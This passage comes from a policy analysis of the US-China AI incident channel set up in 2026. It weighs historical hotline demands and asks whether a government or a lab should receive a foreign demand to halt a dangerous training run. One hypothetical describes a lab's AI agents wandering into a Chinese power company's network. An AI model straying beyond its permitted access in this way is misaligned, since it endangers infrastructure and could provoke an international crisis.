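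The case also suggests warning the researchers' home governments. Many AI researchers work outside the country where they were born, and their home governments could offer them jobs, as West Germany did. This would be slow and would do little about a training run that ends next month.

### The US-China incident channel

By autumn 2026 the United States and China were setting up a channel that looked more suitable for urgent messages about AI. On 20 September, in Manhattan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls. Trump and Xi agreed to a channel at their summit in Washington later that week.

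Each side was suspicious of the other's motives for the talks. Asia Times (2026) reported before the summit that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had called for them because it feared that China was gaining the advantage. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), Trump told reporters after discussing AI with Xi that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead. If each side thinks the other wants to talk because it is losing, it will suspect the same motive behind a demand to stop.

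China's foreign ministry announced "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), used almost the same words but referred to "SI incidents", because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". Both governments also announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

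Neither text defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor who commented for AFP, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and "who sits at each end".

On 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". In EconoTimes' account of his remarks, a government would use the channel to report an incident involving its own models. An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, described a broader purpose that included warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world.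 Neither account mentions telling the other side to stop a project.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called on both countries to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

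None of these accounts of the Shenzhen meeting names the offices that will staff the incident channel, and two days before the summit EconoTimes could find no public statement about it either. Bessent runs the Treasury, and his counterpart in the September talks, He Lifeng, is responsible for economic policy. If their staff also run the channel, a warning that threatens sabotage of a data centre could go to an official who normally deals with tariffs. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could settle the question there.

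### Using the channel to demand a halt

Governments have used crisis channels to make demands. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson over the hotline between Moscow and Washington that if Israel did not stop fighting within hours, the Soviet Union would take steps that could include military action. Johnson moved American warships closer to Syria, the fighting stopped that day, and the two governments went on using the hotline for years.

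An American message in 2016 is a closer match. In 2013 the United States and Russia had agreed to report dangerous cyber incidents over a link between their nuclear risk centres. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to tell Moscow that interference in the coming presidential election would be unacceptable. The warning reached the right government quickly, and Russia confirmed receipt the next day. But the link did not speed up a useful answer. Russia responded to the accusation only after the election, when it denied it through the same channel.

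These cases suggest that one demand need not ruin a channel. But Washington and Moscow had much more practice with crisis messages than Washington and Beijing have. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The following February its defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary soon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing could easily suspend the AI channel if the first important message over it were a threat.

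A demand could also make both sides less willing to report real incidents. Suppose an American lab's AI agents wander into the network of a Chinese power company. If Washington says nothing, there is a 10% chance that Beijing mistakes this for an attack, which would harm the United States by 100 units. An alert reduces the chance to 2%, so it is worth 8 units. But Beijing might later cite the alert to demand that the lab stop training, which would be a loss of 40 units for Washington. Sending the alert then makes sense only if the chance of such a demand is below 20%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a few demands could discourage the reports that the channel was meant to carry.

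Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November 2026, worried that after an incident the two countries could not reassure each other that no attack was under way. This would be even harder if the channel had recently carried a threat of sabotage, because the receiver might take the next report of a runaway agent as a cover story.

A demand would also make it harder to agree on what the channel is for. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) argues that thresholds for international action work only if people know what counts as an incident and who has what data at each stage. A training run that is going to plan is not an incident in the ordinary sense, and if either side could report the other's plans as incidents, almost anything might qualify.

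The sender would therefore do better to deliver the demand through an ambassador or a special envoy, and keep the incident channel for accidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. Those links would suit a message about strikes better than the incident channel would, though they are poorly suited to discussing the details of a training run. The incident channel could still be useful once the lab has stopped, for example to explain why the site's power use has briefly risen again.

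### Choosing an addressee

The best choice depends partly on which country is warning the other. The table shows how suitable each possible recipient in the two countries would probably be, based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Question | US government | American lab | Chinese government | Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it stop the run? | Perhaps, but its legal powers are doubtful | Yes, quickly | Yes, once its leaders decide | Yes, but it would ask officials first |
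| Will it understand the claim? | Only with help | Best placed | Only with help | Best placed |
| Can it promise something in return? | Yes, if it can control its labs | Only its own restraint | Yes | Very little |
| Will it keep the message quiet? | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably | Probably, apart from telling the state |
| How will the approach look? | Like diplomacy, or a ruse | Like extortion or foreign influence | Like diplomacy, or a ruse | Like recruitment |

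An American warning should almost certainly go to the Chinese government rather than the lab. A Chinese lab could stop its own work, but it would be very unlikely to do so on American instructions without asking officials. Warning the lab first would only lose time and make the message look like an intelligence operation. The main difficulty would be reaching an official senior enough to order a halt before a ministry that had invested in the lab could suppress the message.

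A Chinese sender might be tempted to warn the lab because American companies can stop faster than their government can make them, and some company leaders have called for slower development. But a lab that paused after a secret Chinese visit would face an investigation if the visit became known, and the same risk might lead other American labs to refuse to pause. The visit could also discredit people in the United States who were already arguing for a slowdown.

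A warning sent only to the government may never reach the lab. If the adviser who receives it doesn't understand the technical claim, or suspects a ruse, the adviser may file it away while the training continues. The adviser may also ask the lab a vague question and get a reassuring answer. If the sender then attacked, it would be punishing a lab that had never heard the demand.

Warning the government and the lab at the same time would avoid this and make it harder for either to misrepresent the message to the other. But more people would know about the warning, so it would be more likely to leak. The government might also resent a foreign state for dealing directly with its companies, and the government and the lab could spend the first week arguing about who should answer.

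A better plan is probably to go to the government first and give it a technical note for the lab. The envoy would deliver the demand, the deadline and the offer of matching restraint to the adviser alone. The note would identify the training run, explain why the sender considers it dangerous and define what would count as stopping. It could leave out the threat, so that the lab's engineers could check the claim without judging a foreign government's intentions. The adviser would decide who saw the note, and the lab would receive it from its own government.

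This plan is still vulnerable to delay, and the note might help the lab's security staff find the sender's source. The envoy could ask the adviser to have technical experts from both sides meet within a week, with government officials present. If the adviser refused, the sender would know early that the message might not have reached the lab.

If the warning goes to the United States, the note's technical argument may matter more than the threat. An adviser with no clear power to stop the run would have to persuade the lab's executives to pause it, and they are more likely to listen to an argument their own engineers have checked. Beijing could order a halt without convincing the engineers, but would need their help to show that the halt was real.
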